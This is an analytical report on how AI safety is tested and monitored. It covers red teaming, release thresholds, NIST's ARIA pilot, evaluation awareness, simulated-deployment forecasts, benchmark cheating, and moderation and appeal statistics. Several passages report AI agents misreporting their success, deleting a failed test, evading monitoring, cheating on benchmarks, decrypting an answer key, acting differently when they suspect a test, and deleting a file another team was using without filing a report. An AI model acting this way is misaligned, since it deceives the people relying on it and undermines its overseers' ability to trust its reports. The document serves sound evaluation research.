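Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, five on single systems such as GPT-4 and Bing Chat and one at the hacker conference DEF CON, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red teaming is, who should do it, or what organisers should publish. Only half of the exercises led to public examples of the harmful behaviour testers found. Companies often left out details of their fixes, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the fixes were adequate. They conclude that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater".

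They also found that the choice of testers affected the results. Crowd workers and conference attendees had about 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to return to subjects where harmful answers came easily, so harder subjects could go untested. Subject experts had far more time and explored different risks in more detail. Two of their exercises lasted six or seven months. Language models used as attackers depended on classifiers to detect harmful replies, and those classifiers covered only certain kinds of offensive language.

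Instructions also mattered. Broad instructions avoid steering testers toward the organiser's concerns, but they can produce findings with little relevance to real use. All this evidence comes from comparing exercises that also differed in models, goals and budgets. An experiment that randomly assigned testers to different instructions would be much more convincing. Feffer and colleagues note that none of the six exercises gave a large crowd open instructions and plenty of time.

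Employment is another source of bias, because a company's own staff may hesitate to recommend blocking a release. Outsiders who would recommend it usually lack the power to block it. All six exercises found problems, but none stopped a release. The companies may have ignored the findings or fixed the faults well enough, and the published record seldom shows which. Outside testing later led to Fable 5's removal from the market, but that required a government order.

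*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* criticises red teaming for lacking standards, but it also contains the best evidence that the method can find problems without them. In every exercise, red teams found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

Other critics accept that red teaming is useful but think companies test the wrong things. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that current practice concentrates on flaws in models and neglects much of what computer security specialists have learned about testing. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which describes Microsoft's experience, acknowledges the scepticism and recommends imitating real attacks on complete products and describing every threat in the same terms. The attack on ChatGPT Agent supports both papers, because it depended on ordinary software flaws as well as on the model.

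The criticism that red-teaming is theatre seems fair when a company says only that experts red-teamed its product. It is much weaker when the threat model, the testers' access, the hours they spent and the definition of success are published, as in some of the work by AISI and Anthropic. Standards have developed since 2024, and AISI published principles for evaluating safeguards in February 2025. But as of mid-2026, companies still had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is.

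### Whether repairs last

There is good evidence that findings lead to repairs, sometimes quickly. OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws within one business day of CAISI's report. AISI's work on biological safeguards produced more than a dozen detailed reports, and in response OpenAI made engineering changes, corrected how it enforced its policies, and trained its classifiers further. Some of the faults were in the product's configuration, which had let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering moderation. AISI judged that the system as a whole had become substantially stronger. AISI counted dozens of vulnerabilities across its projects with OpenAI and Anthropic.

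There is less evidence that the repairs hold. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but a configuration problem in the released version prevented AISI from checking the final result, according to The Decoder. For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers only one technique, and an attacker who finds it blocked will try another. The new classifier also wrongly flags ordinary coding and debugging requests more often than before.

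A company can guard against the return of old faults by saving every successful attack and rerunning it on each new model. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra and added new rounds of automated attacks. In its overview, OpenAI says that Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't report how many of the old jailbreaks still worked. Publishing that number for each release, with the date of each original repair, would be a simple way to show whether repairs last.

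## Regular testing compared with behaviour in use

Rerunning old attacks is one part of regular testing, which benefits users only if the results predict how the system will behave with them.

### Test suites and release thresholds

A test suite usually includes harmful requests, to test whether the model refuses, and harmless requests on similar subjects, to test whether it refuses too often. Some prompts come from real conversations in which an earlier model misbehaved. Agents get simulated jobs in which they run into a warning or restriction. Companies also include coding, science and other capability tests, because a model that gets better at a dangerous task may need stronger safeguards.

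A release threshold is a score a model must reach before the company ships it. The threshold can be absolute, such as failing on no more than 1% of harmful requests, or relative, such as failing no more often than the current model. Luck partly determines whether a model near the threshold passes. Suppose a company uses 1,000 independent prompts and allows ten failures. A model with a true failure rate of 1.3% would pass the test about a quarter of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.7% would fail it about a tenth of the time. More prompts would make both mistakes less likely, but they wouldn't help if the prompts were unlike real use.

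If a model scores below the threshold, the company can retrain it, add a filter or limit who gets access, and then run the test suite again. Several rounds of this can raise the score without improving behaviour on anything outside the suite, so it makes sense to hide some of the prompts from the people making the changes.

### The ARIA pilot

Few studies have tried different kinds of testing on the same products. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did so in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) pilot, to which five organisations submitted seven applications (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, 2025). NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) set out three levels of testing. Model testing confirms what an application can do, red teaming puts it under stress, and field testing examines how people engage with it in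 regular use.

The tasks were harmless stand-ins for more serious risks. A television application had to discuss a series without spoilers, much as another system might have to withhold private or dangerous information. A meal planner had to respect dietary needs, which stood in for risks of personalisation such as harmful bias. A travel planner had to avoid stating falsehoods with confidence.

Model testing used scripts of three to eight prompts. The meal script began with a request for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs, then added requirements such as a nut allergy, coeliac disease and a $50 budget. Red teamers tried to make the applications break their rules, for instance by getting driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. An application could break its rules by giving prohibited information or withholding permitted information. Field testers planned a meal or trip of their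 own and stopped when they had what they needed.

NIST (2025) reports that seven annotators judged 508 dialogues. The red teamers and field testers also answered questionnaires. NIST converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk, and averaged them within each level. An application's overall score was the highest of its three levels. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, discuss the results for three applications, which involved 51 red teamers and 19 field testers:

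| Level | Travel planner | Television | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

Each application got its worst score at a different level of testing. A company that used only scripted tests would have seen almost nothing wrong with the travel planner, and one that used only field testers would have missed most of the meal planner's faults.

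The travel planner scored a perfect 0.0 for outdated information in model testing, but 3.18 in red teaming and 2.81 in field testing. The model testing script covered a single weekend trip to Baltimore, so it may not have included anything that had changed.

Field testers found the television application unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying. Scripted tests could not have produced those complaints, because nobody in them uses the application for a purpose of their own. But the same testers gave it 0.0 for spoilers, the best possible score, while annotators gave the field sessions 3.26 for broken rules. People who haven't seen a series may not recognise a spoiler. Annotators also counted withheld information, which may explain part of the gap. Users' complaints would have been a poor guide to whether this application followed its rules.

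For the meal planner, annotators scored basic functionality at 9.00 in model testing and 1.88 in field testing, where higher is worse. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems, that the model may handle scripted prompts badly, or that the script may not represent how people plan meals. Users missing problems can't fully explain the gap, because the annotators also read the field sessions and found much less wrong in them. The high scores came from small samples.

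Red teaming was best at getting the applications to break rules. All three scored worse on this item with red teamers than with field testers, and two also scored worse with red teamers than with the scripts.

The pilot is better evidence that the levels differ than of how much they differ. NIST did not calculate the uncertainty in the scores, and it warns against comparing the applications with each other. In 111 of 741 uncalibrated judgements, annotators could not tell whether an application had broken a rule. The scores for superfluous information were almost identical for all three applications within each level, which suggests that this item measured something other than the applications. Field testers worked on assigned tasks in a test environment, so the pilot compares three kinds of test and has no data on what happened to real customers.

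### Harms that depend on the user

Some harms appear only when a person brings feelings, mistakes or a medical history to the conversation. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 cites two studies as evidence that benchmark scores can miss such harms, one of more than 300,000 medical interactions and one of models tuned to sound warm. The warm models made more mistakes and more often endorsed users' false beliefs, especially when users said they were sad. Their scores stayed about the same on standard benchmarks, whose questions usually don't mention a user's feelings. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2025, when an update to GPT-4o did well in testing but flattered users after release.

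Researchers can also look directly for misbehaviour in real sessions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 coding agent sessions. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then told the user it had converted the tests.

### Agents that misread the test

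*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that all six models had lower success rates in tests than in production (real use). The study looked at long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle, and compared the agent's decisions with similar ones in production. The gap is the opposite of the usual worry about evaluation awareness, which is that models will behave well in tests and badly afterwards.

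This is probably because the models guessed wrong about what the test was for. The gap was largest for models that most often stated a wrong objective. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate. When researchers also told it what the evaluation measured, the success rate moved substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. The swing reached 74 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol, according to SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*. An agent that thinks a test rewards persistence might push past a restriction that it would respect in actual use.

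*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a related pattern in a smaller open model, Qwen3-32B. The model was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries.

Other evidence supports the more familiar worry. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took an illegitimate shortcut in 34% of runs in one test environment. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and its author calls it tentative. The result doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's, because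 the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

A model that notices a test may behave more or less safely than it otherwise would, so knowing how often it noticed is not enough to correct its safety score. Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed. The criticism is fair, because without that estimate a reader can't tell whether the audits made the model look safer or less safe than it is.

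*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* surveys possible remedies, including suppressing models' awareness of being tested, limiting what they learn about evaluations in training, and making tests more like real use. If a model's guess about a test's purpose matters more than its awareness of being tested, suppressing that awareness may not do much on its own.

### Tests rebuilt from real conversations

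OpenAI has tried to make tests more realistic by starting from what users wrote. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders count the known kinds. The resulting rates are forecasts, which the company can check against real traffic after release.

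The researchers applied this to about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of ChatGPT models between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content and deceiving the user about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they finalised the forecasts before looking at the production rates.

OpenAI's "challenging prompts" are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and they test only for prohibited content. In 13 cases where the real rate of such content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction 12 times and the challenging prompts 7 times. The sample is small, but 7 out of 13 is about what chance would produce. This result casts doubt on any release threshold that requires a new model to do no worse than the old one on a set of unusually hard prompts. Such prompts remain useful for seeing how a model behaves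 under pressure.

The simulation was not clearly more accurate than the much simpler forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. Many rates had hardly changed, so a forecast of no change was hard to improve on. Companies most need to know about the larger changes, and where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in 8 of 11 cases.

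The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the test setup and the live product rather than to changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the live setup, the largest error would have fallen from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. The method did well at discovering the fault, however, and when the researchers went back to GPT-5.1, where calculator hacking first appeared, they found that their audit would have revealed it before release.

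The rebuilt conversations also look much less like tests. A model asked to tell tests from real traffic labelled at least 98.9% of each traditional suite as tests, compared with 5.1% of the rebuilt conversations and 5.4% of the real ones.

The method can miss several kinds of failure. The same graders label the simulated and the real conversations, so a harm they can't recognise goes uncounted in both and the forecast still looks accurate. The new model writes only one reply, which gives it little chance to mislead a user over many messages, although preliminary experiments with more messages did not improve the forecasts much. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of 1 million. Old conversations can't show how people will use a feature that didn't exist at the time.

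Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services that change. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate those services for coding agents. When the imitating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code and other aids, a model trying to pick out the real session did no better than chance.

Outsiders who lack access to a company's private conversations can use public ones. The researchers' forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.4 when they started from WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.8 when they used recent private data. Even without the company's cooperation, an external auditor could therefore get a rough idea of which failures are common, at least in ordinary chat.

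### Drift after release

A test result can also go out of date while a model is in use. In Williams and colleagues' data, the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more during a single model's time in service than between models. Changes to the system prompt and other adjustments may explain part of this variation. A company that tests only when it releases a new model would miss such changes, and users would still see the same product name.

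Users also change how they use a product, finding new purposes for it and bringing up new subjects from the news. A fixed test suite doesn't cover these changes because its prompts stay the same, so a steady score shows only that the system handles the old prompts as it did before.

### Repeated public tests and saturation

In December 2026, Gray Swan, the company behind the 2025 agent competition, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of repeated safety tests. It covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. The company keeps the test items private so that they do not end up in training data.

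*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Across 20 models, cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, so a customer needs the result for the exact model, not just for the developer.

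A range that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, but smaller differences depend on the choice of scenarios. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). But on the benchmark that peralice helped to build, Fable cheated about 10% of the time and Opus about 30%. Rates may also be low partly because models recognise the scenarios as tests.

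As models improve, a benchmark can become saturated, meaning that nearly every new model scores close to the maximum. The benchmark then no longer distinguishes between models, and by the rule of three even a perfect score only sets an upper limit on the failure rate. Saturation can also be misleading. Anthropic called Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, saturated after Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly all of it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) later audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of the passes. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but models solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating.

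Published answers can also inflate scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains how answers to a web-search benchmark leaked into papers and blog posts, where a model can find them during the test. In some cases, Claude recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answer key. Private test items, like Gray Swan's, reduce this problem, but outsiders then have to trust the testers' description of them.

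### Catching known failures

Regular tests work best when a company already knows what can go wrong. Suppose an update brings back an old fault in 5% of the situations that used to trigger it. A suite with 200 independent prompts for that fault would catch at least one failure more than 99.9% of the time. The suite costs little to run and can run after every change, and running the same prompts on the old and new versions shows which is worse. Neither user reports nor human review can do this before the update reaches anyone.

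Real incidents are a good source of such prompts. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after the model caused several incidents, then turned the failures into tests. The company reports that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. Most test suites lack this link. But OpenAI could write the tests only because it had noticed the incidents.

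## Company records and field tests of user reporting

Companies learn of incidents from classifiers, users and employees. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some totals for the incidents they detected and the actions they took. Most of these totals measure activity, such as reports sent or accounts closed, and few measure how often those actions were right or how many harmful cases the company missed.

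### What the totals count

OpenAI sent 126,597 child-safety reports to NCMEC between January and June 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. It sent 75,027 in the same months of 2025. The 69% rise could be due to more abuse, more users or better detection, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of users or uploads, which would help tell these apart.

OpenAI explains in its 2025 figures that it may file several reports about the same user or image, so the totals don't show the number of offenders or distinct images either. They include repeat reports of an image that turns up in another account and follow-up reports that add information about severe cases.

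Anthropic's child-safety figures have grown much faster. The company reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second, then 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. The unit changed from pieces of content to reports, so the last figure isn't strictly comparable. Anthropic described only hash matching in August 2025 but also listed classifiers by January 2026. Some of the growth may therefore come from broader detection, although the classifier for new material produced only 2,018 of the 2026 reports. The three categories listed for 2026 add up to 14,825, which leaves 254 reports unexplained.

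OpenAI's figure of more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 is harder still to interpret. It has no baseline or outcomes, and Rijo points out that OpenAI also didn't name the countries or agencies involved, or separate threats against particular people from broader plots. OpenAI wrote that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news stories. Two cases show that a referral can lead to police action, but not how often it does, or how many of the referrals were false alarms.

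OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, with the first due in early 2027 and covering July to December 2026. It will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but OpenAI hasn't committed to particular metrics. The blog Bot Mutiny noted in *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) that the announcement omitted the numbers of chats ended, accounts banned and users wrongly treated as under 18. For referrals, the most useful additions would be the number of cases reviewers considered and the number police later judged credible.

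| Published figure | What it measures | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 126,597 child-safety reports | Activity | Distinct users and images, uploads checked, material missed |
| OpenAI: more than 200 police referrals | Activity | Cases reviewed, outcomes, dangerous users never referred |
| Anthropic: 11.4 million bans | Activity | Total accounts, reasons for the bans |
| Anthropic: 42,000 successful appeals out of 398,000 | Accuracy, in part | Mistakes affecting users who did not appeal |

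### What European law adds

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to publish reports on their moderation at least once a year. The reports should include the error rate of automated moderation, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. For 2024, OpenAI responded to this requirement by describing its quality checks and reporting that a new moderation model had improved by 42% on an internal test. OpenAI gave no starting score, so readers can't work out how often the model was wrong.

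The counting rules in the DSA reports also make the totals easy to misread. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that one piece of content can lead to several actions, and that OpenAI files warnings under a heading for suspensions, so the figures under that heading include users who were only warned. OpenAI also sorts user notices by the violation the reporter alleged, even when its reviewers found a different violation or none, so a large total for self-harm would not mean that reviewers had confirmed that many cases.

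Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the DSA. It notes that the official templates don't always suit a service like Claude.ai. Regulators designed them mainly for companies that host what users post.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, making it subject to stricter rules. It was the first chatbot to receive such a designation, and OpenAI was given four months to comply (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). Services in this tier must report every six months and undergo a yearly audit.

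The one denominator OpenAI has published is for ChatGPT's search feature, which had about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* help page. The child-safety and referral totals aren't limited to search or to the EU, so dividing them by this number would be meaningless.

### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic has published the same three figures for four half-years, beginning with the one Anthropic released in February 2025. They allow a rough comparison over time:

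| Period | Bans | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose roughly eightfold, while successful appeals rose about 25-fold. A much larger enforcement effort may have caught more innocent users. Anthropic may also have become more willing to reverse bans, or the mix of bans may have changed. In mid-2025, its description of bans mentioned only the usage policy, but it now also covers breaches of the terms of service and the rules on supported countries. Appeal success rates broken down by the reason for the ban would help distinguish between these explanations.

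If every successful appeal corrected a real mistake, Anthropic made at least 42,000 wrongful bans. If users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, the total would be about 1.2 million. The second assumption is probably too pessimistic, because someone running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each one. Still, the published figures don't narrow the range much, and a wrongful ban can cut someone off from their work.

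### Appeals on large platforms

Social media offers far more data on appeals than chatbots do. Since the DSA took effect, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed to them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which uses the platforms' own reports, puts the rate at 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025. Google Search listed another 17.8 million complaints without giving outcomes.

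The rates differ widely between services. YouTube reversed 9.6% of the complaints it decided, Snapchat 11.8%, TikTok 46.2%, Amazon 67.1% and the clothing retailer SHEIN 93.5%. The services probably receive different kinds of complaint, since it is unlikely that SHEIN's original decisions were wrong nearly ten times as often as YouTube's. For example, a seller might get a product listing back by supplying a missing document, and the original removal may still have been correct.

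Reversals on appeal are a biased estimate of error. People are more likely to appeal decisions they believe were wrong, so the reversal rate among appeals probably exceeds the error rate among all decisions. But the number of reversals will usually be smaller than the number of mistakes, because many people who were wrongly moderated never appeal. The platform also reviews its own decisions, and it can uphold a mistake or reverse a correct decision.

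A platform's treatment of complainers can also affect the figures. YouTube issued about 1.5 million of the 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the same half-year. Its reversal rate may be low because it receives unusually many frivolous appeals or because it judges appeals more strictly than other platforms. The totals are consistent with either explanation.

Independent review removes one of these biases. Appeals Centre Europe is certified under the DSA to settle disputes between users and six social media platforms. It overturned the platform's decision in 59% of the roughly 2,900 cases where it could examine the content, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026. People who take a dispute this far presumably have stronger cases than most, so the 59% figure, like the platforms' own figures, is not an overall error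 rate.

In another 7,378 cases, or 72% of all its decisions, the Centre never received the content. It usually decides such cases for the user by default. Counting these defaults as errors would raise the platforms' failure rate from 59% to 88%, even though the Centre never saw the content in most cases. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* gives a figure of 85.5% for all such bodies, which probably includes defaults too. The European Commission's figure for the first half of 2025 was 52% of closed cases.

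The Centre's account suspension cases are the most relevant to chatbot bans. It received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but platforms supplied enough material for it to decide fewer than 150. It overturned the suspension in 35% of the cases it decided. Outside reviewers of a chatbot ban would face the same problem, and it would be worse because the evidence may be a long private conversation.

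Most appeals concern action against a user, so they reveal false alarms but give no information about recall. The Centre also hears from people who reported something that a platform then left up. It sided with them in 63% of the cases it could examine, and in 70% of those about hate speech. These disputes can reveal harmful content that a platform's reviewers looked at and wrongly dismissed, but not content that nobody reported.

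### Using reversals as a lower bound

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) proposes treating reversals on appeal as a lower bound on error, which can disprove a company's claim even though it is a biased estimate. Suppose a company removes 1,000,000 posts and aims for no more than 5,000 wrongful removals. If it later reverses 8,000 of those removals on appeal, it has missed the target, however many other mistakes went unappealed. If it reverses 2,000, it may or may not have met the target. The reversals have to concern the same batch of decisions, since an appeal decided in July may be about a removal in May. The paper credits Schwemer (2024) with observing earlier that complaints understate error and suggesting that companies estimate how many wrongful decisions go unappealed.

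The same reasoning applies to Anthropic. Its 42,000 reversals equal 0.37% of its bans in the first half of 2026. If they were correct and concerned bans from that period, the wrongful ban rate was at least 0.37%, which rules out a claim of 0.3% but not one of 0.5%.

Platforms' stated accuracy can be checked in a similar way. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the performance figures that eight platforms gave for their automated moderation in the second half of 2025:

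| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook reported almost perfect accuracy while catching only about half of the violations. This is possible because nearly all posts are harmless, and accuracy counts every harmless post that the system correctly leaves alone. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure to request from a chatbot company. YouTube's recall of 0.15% is so low that it may reflect a different definition or a reporting mistake.

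In that half-year, TikTok reported taking 258.7 million moderation actions on its own initiative under its terms. If 97.6% of them were right, about 6.2 million were wrong. But TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints, more than the total errors its precision figure seems to allow. The figure could still be correct, because it applies to automated systems, while the complaints may include human decisions, partial reversals and complaints from people whose reports TikTok had rejected. An auditor could ask TikTok to explain the discrepancy.

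Platforms must send the European Commission a record of each moderation action and also publish totals, and the two should match. Snapchat sent records of 1,755,538 actions prompted by user notices, but its published report counted 2,961. X published a total of 388,095 such actions and sent no records of them. Although the Commission had introduced common templates for that period, Trujillo and colleagues found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness at every platform.

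### How user reports work

Some ways of reporting give a company more information than others. A thumbs-down takes one tap, but the user may only mean that the answer was too long. A report button usually asks for a reason. A web form takes more effort but lets people describe the problem. OpenAI provides one for EU users who want to report illegal content, asks them to write in English, and uses its own translation tools if they can't.

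People who don't use the product can complain too, but only about what reaches them, such as a shared conversation, a fake image of themselves or a custom chatbot in a public store. Under the DSA, national regulators can name "trusted flaggers", organisations with expertise in illegal content whose notices platforms must handle first.

A reviewer then has to sort the reports. OpenAI first checks whether the content breaks the company's terms. If it doesn't, and the person reporting it has alleged that it is illegal, OpenAI assesses it under the relevant law. People who report content often choose the wrong category, and Trujillo and colleagues cite research on how hard it is for people without legal training to classify possibly illegal content. OpenAI acts on the violation its reviewers find, and closes the report if they find none.

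For published material, the company can disable a shared link, block a search result or remove a custom chatbot from its store. Deleting a harmful reply from a private chat achieves little because the user has already read it. It is more useful to change the model or a filter so that other people don't get the same reply. That takes longer, and the person who reported the reply may never find out whether the company made the change.

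Formal notices from users account for a tiny share of moderation on large platforms. Facebook reported about 156,000 actions following notices of illegal content, including those from trusted flaggers, and 171.8 million that it took on its own initiative under its terms. Notices led to about one action in 1,100. This probably understates what users contribute, because the notices cover only allegedly illegal content. Some notices may also identify cases that automated systems would never have found.

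### Who does not report

People who got what they wanted rarely complain, whether they were planning an attack or enjoyed a reply that flattered a delusion. Others don't recognise the problem, as may have happened with spoilers in the ARIA pilot. Someone in a crisis may notice that a reply was harmful but lack the energy to fill in a report form, and a child may not know that the form exists.

People who report problems are also unrepresentative of those who notice them. Eligible disputes at Appeals Centre Europe rose ninefold between April 2025 and March 2026, partly because it began accepting new types of dispute and covering more platforms. The Centre attributes its busiest month to strong engagement from user groups. A rise in complaints may therefore reflect an organised campaign or a new reporting button, and a company that ranked problems by number of reports would favour the concerns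 of people who are better at making complaints.

Companies create some of the barriers themselves. The European Commission has issued preliminary findings against platforms over their reporting and appeal routes. In *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026), the law firm RPC advises companies to simplify these routes or risk fines of up to 6% of global revenue. The accounting firm KPMG found that 43% of the 2024–25 audit reports under the DSA gave a negative opinion on platforms' duty to tell people what happened to their reports, the worst result for any requirement. People who never hear back have less reason to report again, although this effect still needs to be measured for chatbots.

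### The Digital Hate test

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an advocacy group, tested OpenAI's reporting form in September 2025. Its researchers created a ChatGPT account for "Mimi", a fictional 13-year-old girl in Dublin, and used a VPN to make her appear to be in Ireland. They kept the default settings but opted out of having the chats used for training. On 16 September they held two conversations with the model, one about self-harm and suicide and the other about eating disorders. When the model did not readily answer, they sometimes gave a pretext.

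The next day they picked the 20 most harmful replies and reported each one, choosing the matching category on the form. The replies included fictional suicide notes and instructions for a very low-calorie diet. The researchers watched Mimi's inbox for two weeks. OpenAI answered one report, after seven days, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Its message didn't identify the report, address the harmful reply or offer a next step. CCDH's account includes no comment from OpenAI.

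The result is troubling because the reporter appeared to be a child and the subject was suicide. A company that prioritised reports by severity would surely put these near the top. But CCDH measured only replies to the reporter, not what OpenAI did with the reports. Reviewers could have read all 20 and passed them to the people who train the model without writing back, or nobody may have read any of them.

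All 20 reports also came from one account on one day and concerned only two conversations, so OpenAI may have merged them as duplicates. Even if the reports had been independent, one answer in 20 would be compatible with a true response rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. CCDH didn't send matching reports from an adult's account, so the test can't show whether OpenAI treats children's reports differently. The form is for reporting illegal content, and some of the harmful replies may have been legal.

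Brandstätter (2025) reported the findings in *ChatGPT's reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns* while the European Commission was still deciding whether to place ChatGPT under its stricter rules. Repeating the test would be more informative now that the Commission has done so. Researchers could use many accounts with different ages and languages, and follow up for longer than two weeks. They could also test whether reports lead to safer replies, which matters more than whether they lead to emails, by asking the model the same questions before and after reporting and comparing the results with a matched set of questions that they leave unreported.

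### Whether feedback changes the system

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, ran roughly this kind of experiment on YouTube. *Does This Button Work?* (2022) used a browser extension that let volunteers reject videos they didn't want. Mozilla randomly assigned the volunteers to groups, and the extension sent YouTube a different kind of feedback for each group, such as a dislike or a request to stop recommending the channel. It sent no feedback for the control group. The researchers then compared how often YouTube kept recommending videos similar to the rejected ones.

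Of the buttons, the one for blocking a channel worked best, but it prevented fewer than half of the unwanted recommendations. The "dislike" and "not interested" buttons had only small effects. Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a survey of frustrated users, although people who install such an extension may not be typical.

The experiment is old, and it tested a recommendation system that was supposed to adapt to each person. A thumbs-down on a chatbot's reply has a less definite purpose. It may influence a later version of the model, along with millions of other ratings, without changing anything for the person who gave it. But the same design would work well for chatbots. A company could randomly choose which kinds of reported failure to send to its training team first, then measure how quickly each kind became rarer. Outsiders would know whether the report button works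 only if the company published the result.

### Disclosing flaws across companies

Researchers who find a serious flaw need something better than a report button. In computer security, they usually follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the software maker privately, the maker confirms and fixes the flaw, and the finder publishes the details once users have had time to update. When a flaw affects several makers, a neutral coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can help them act together.

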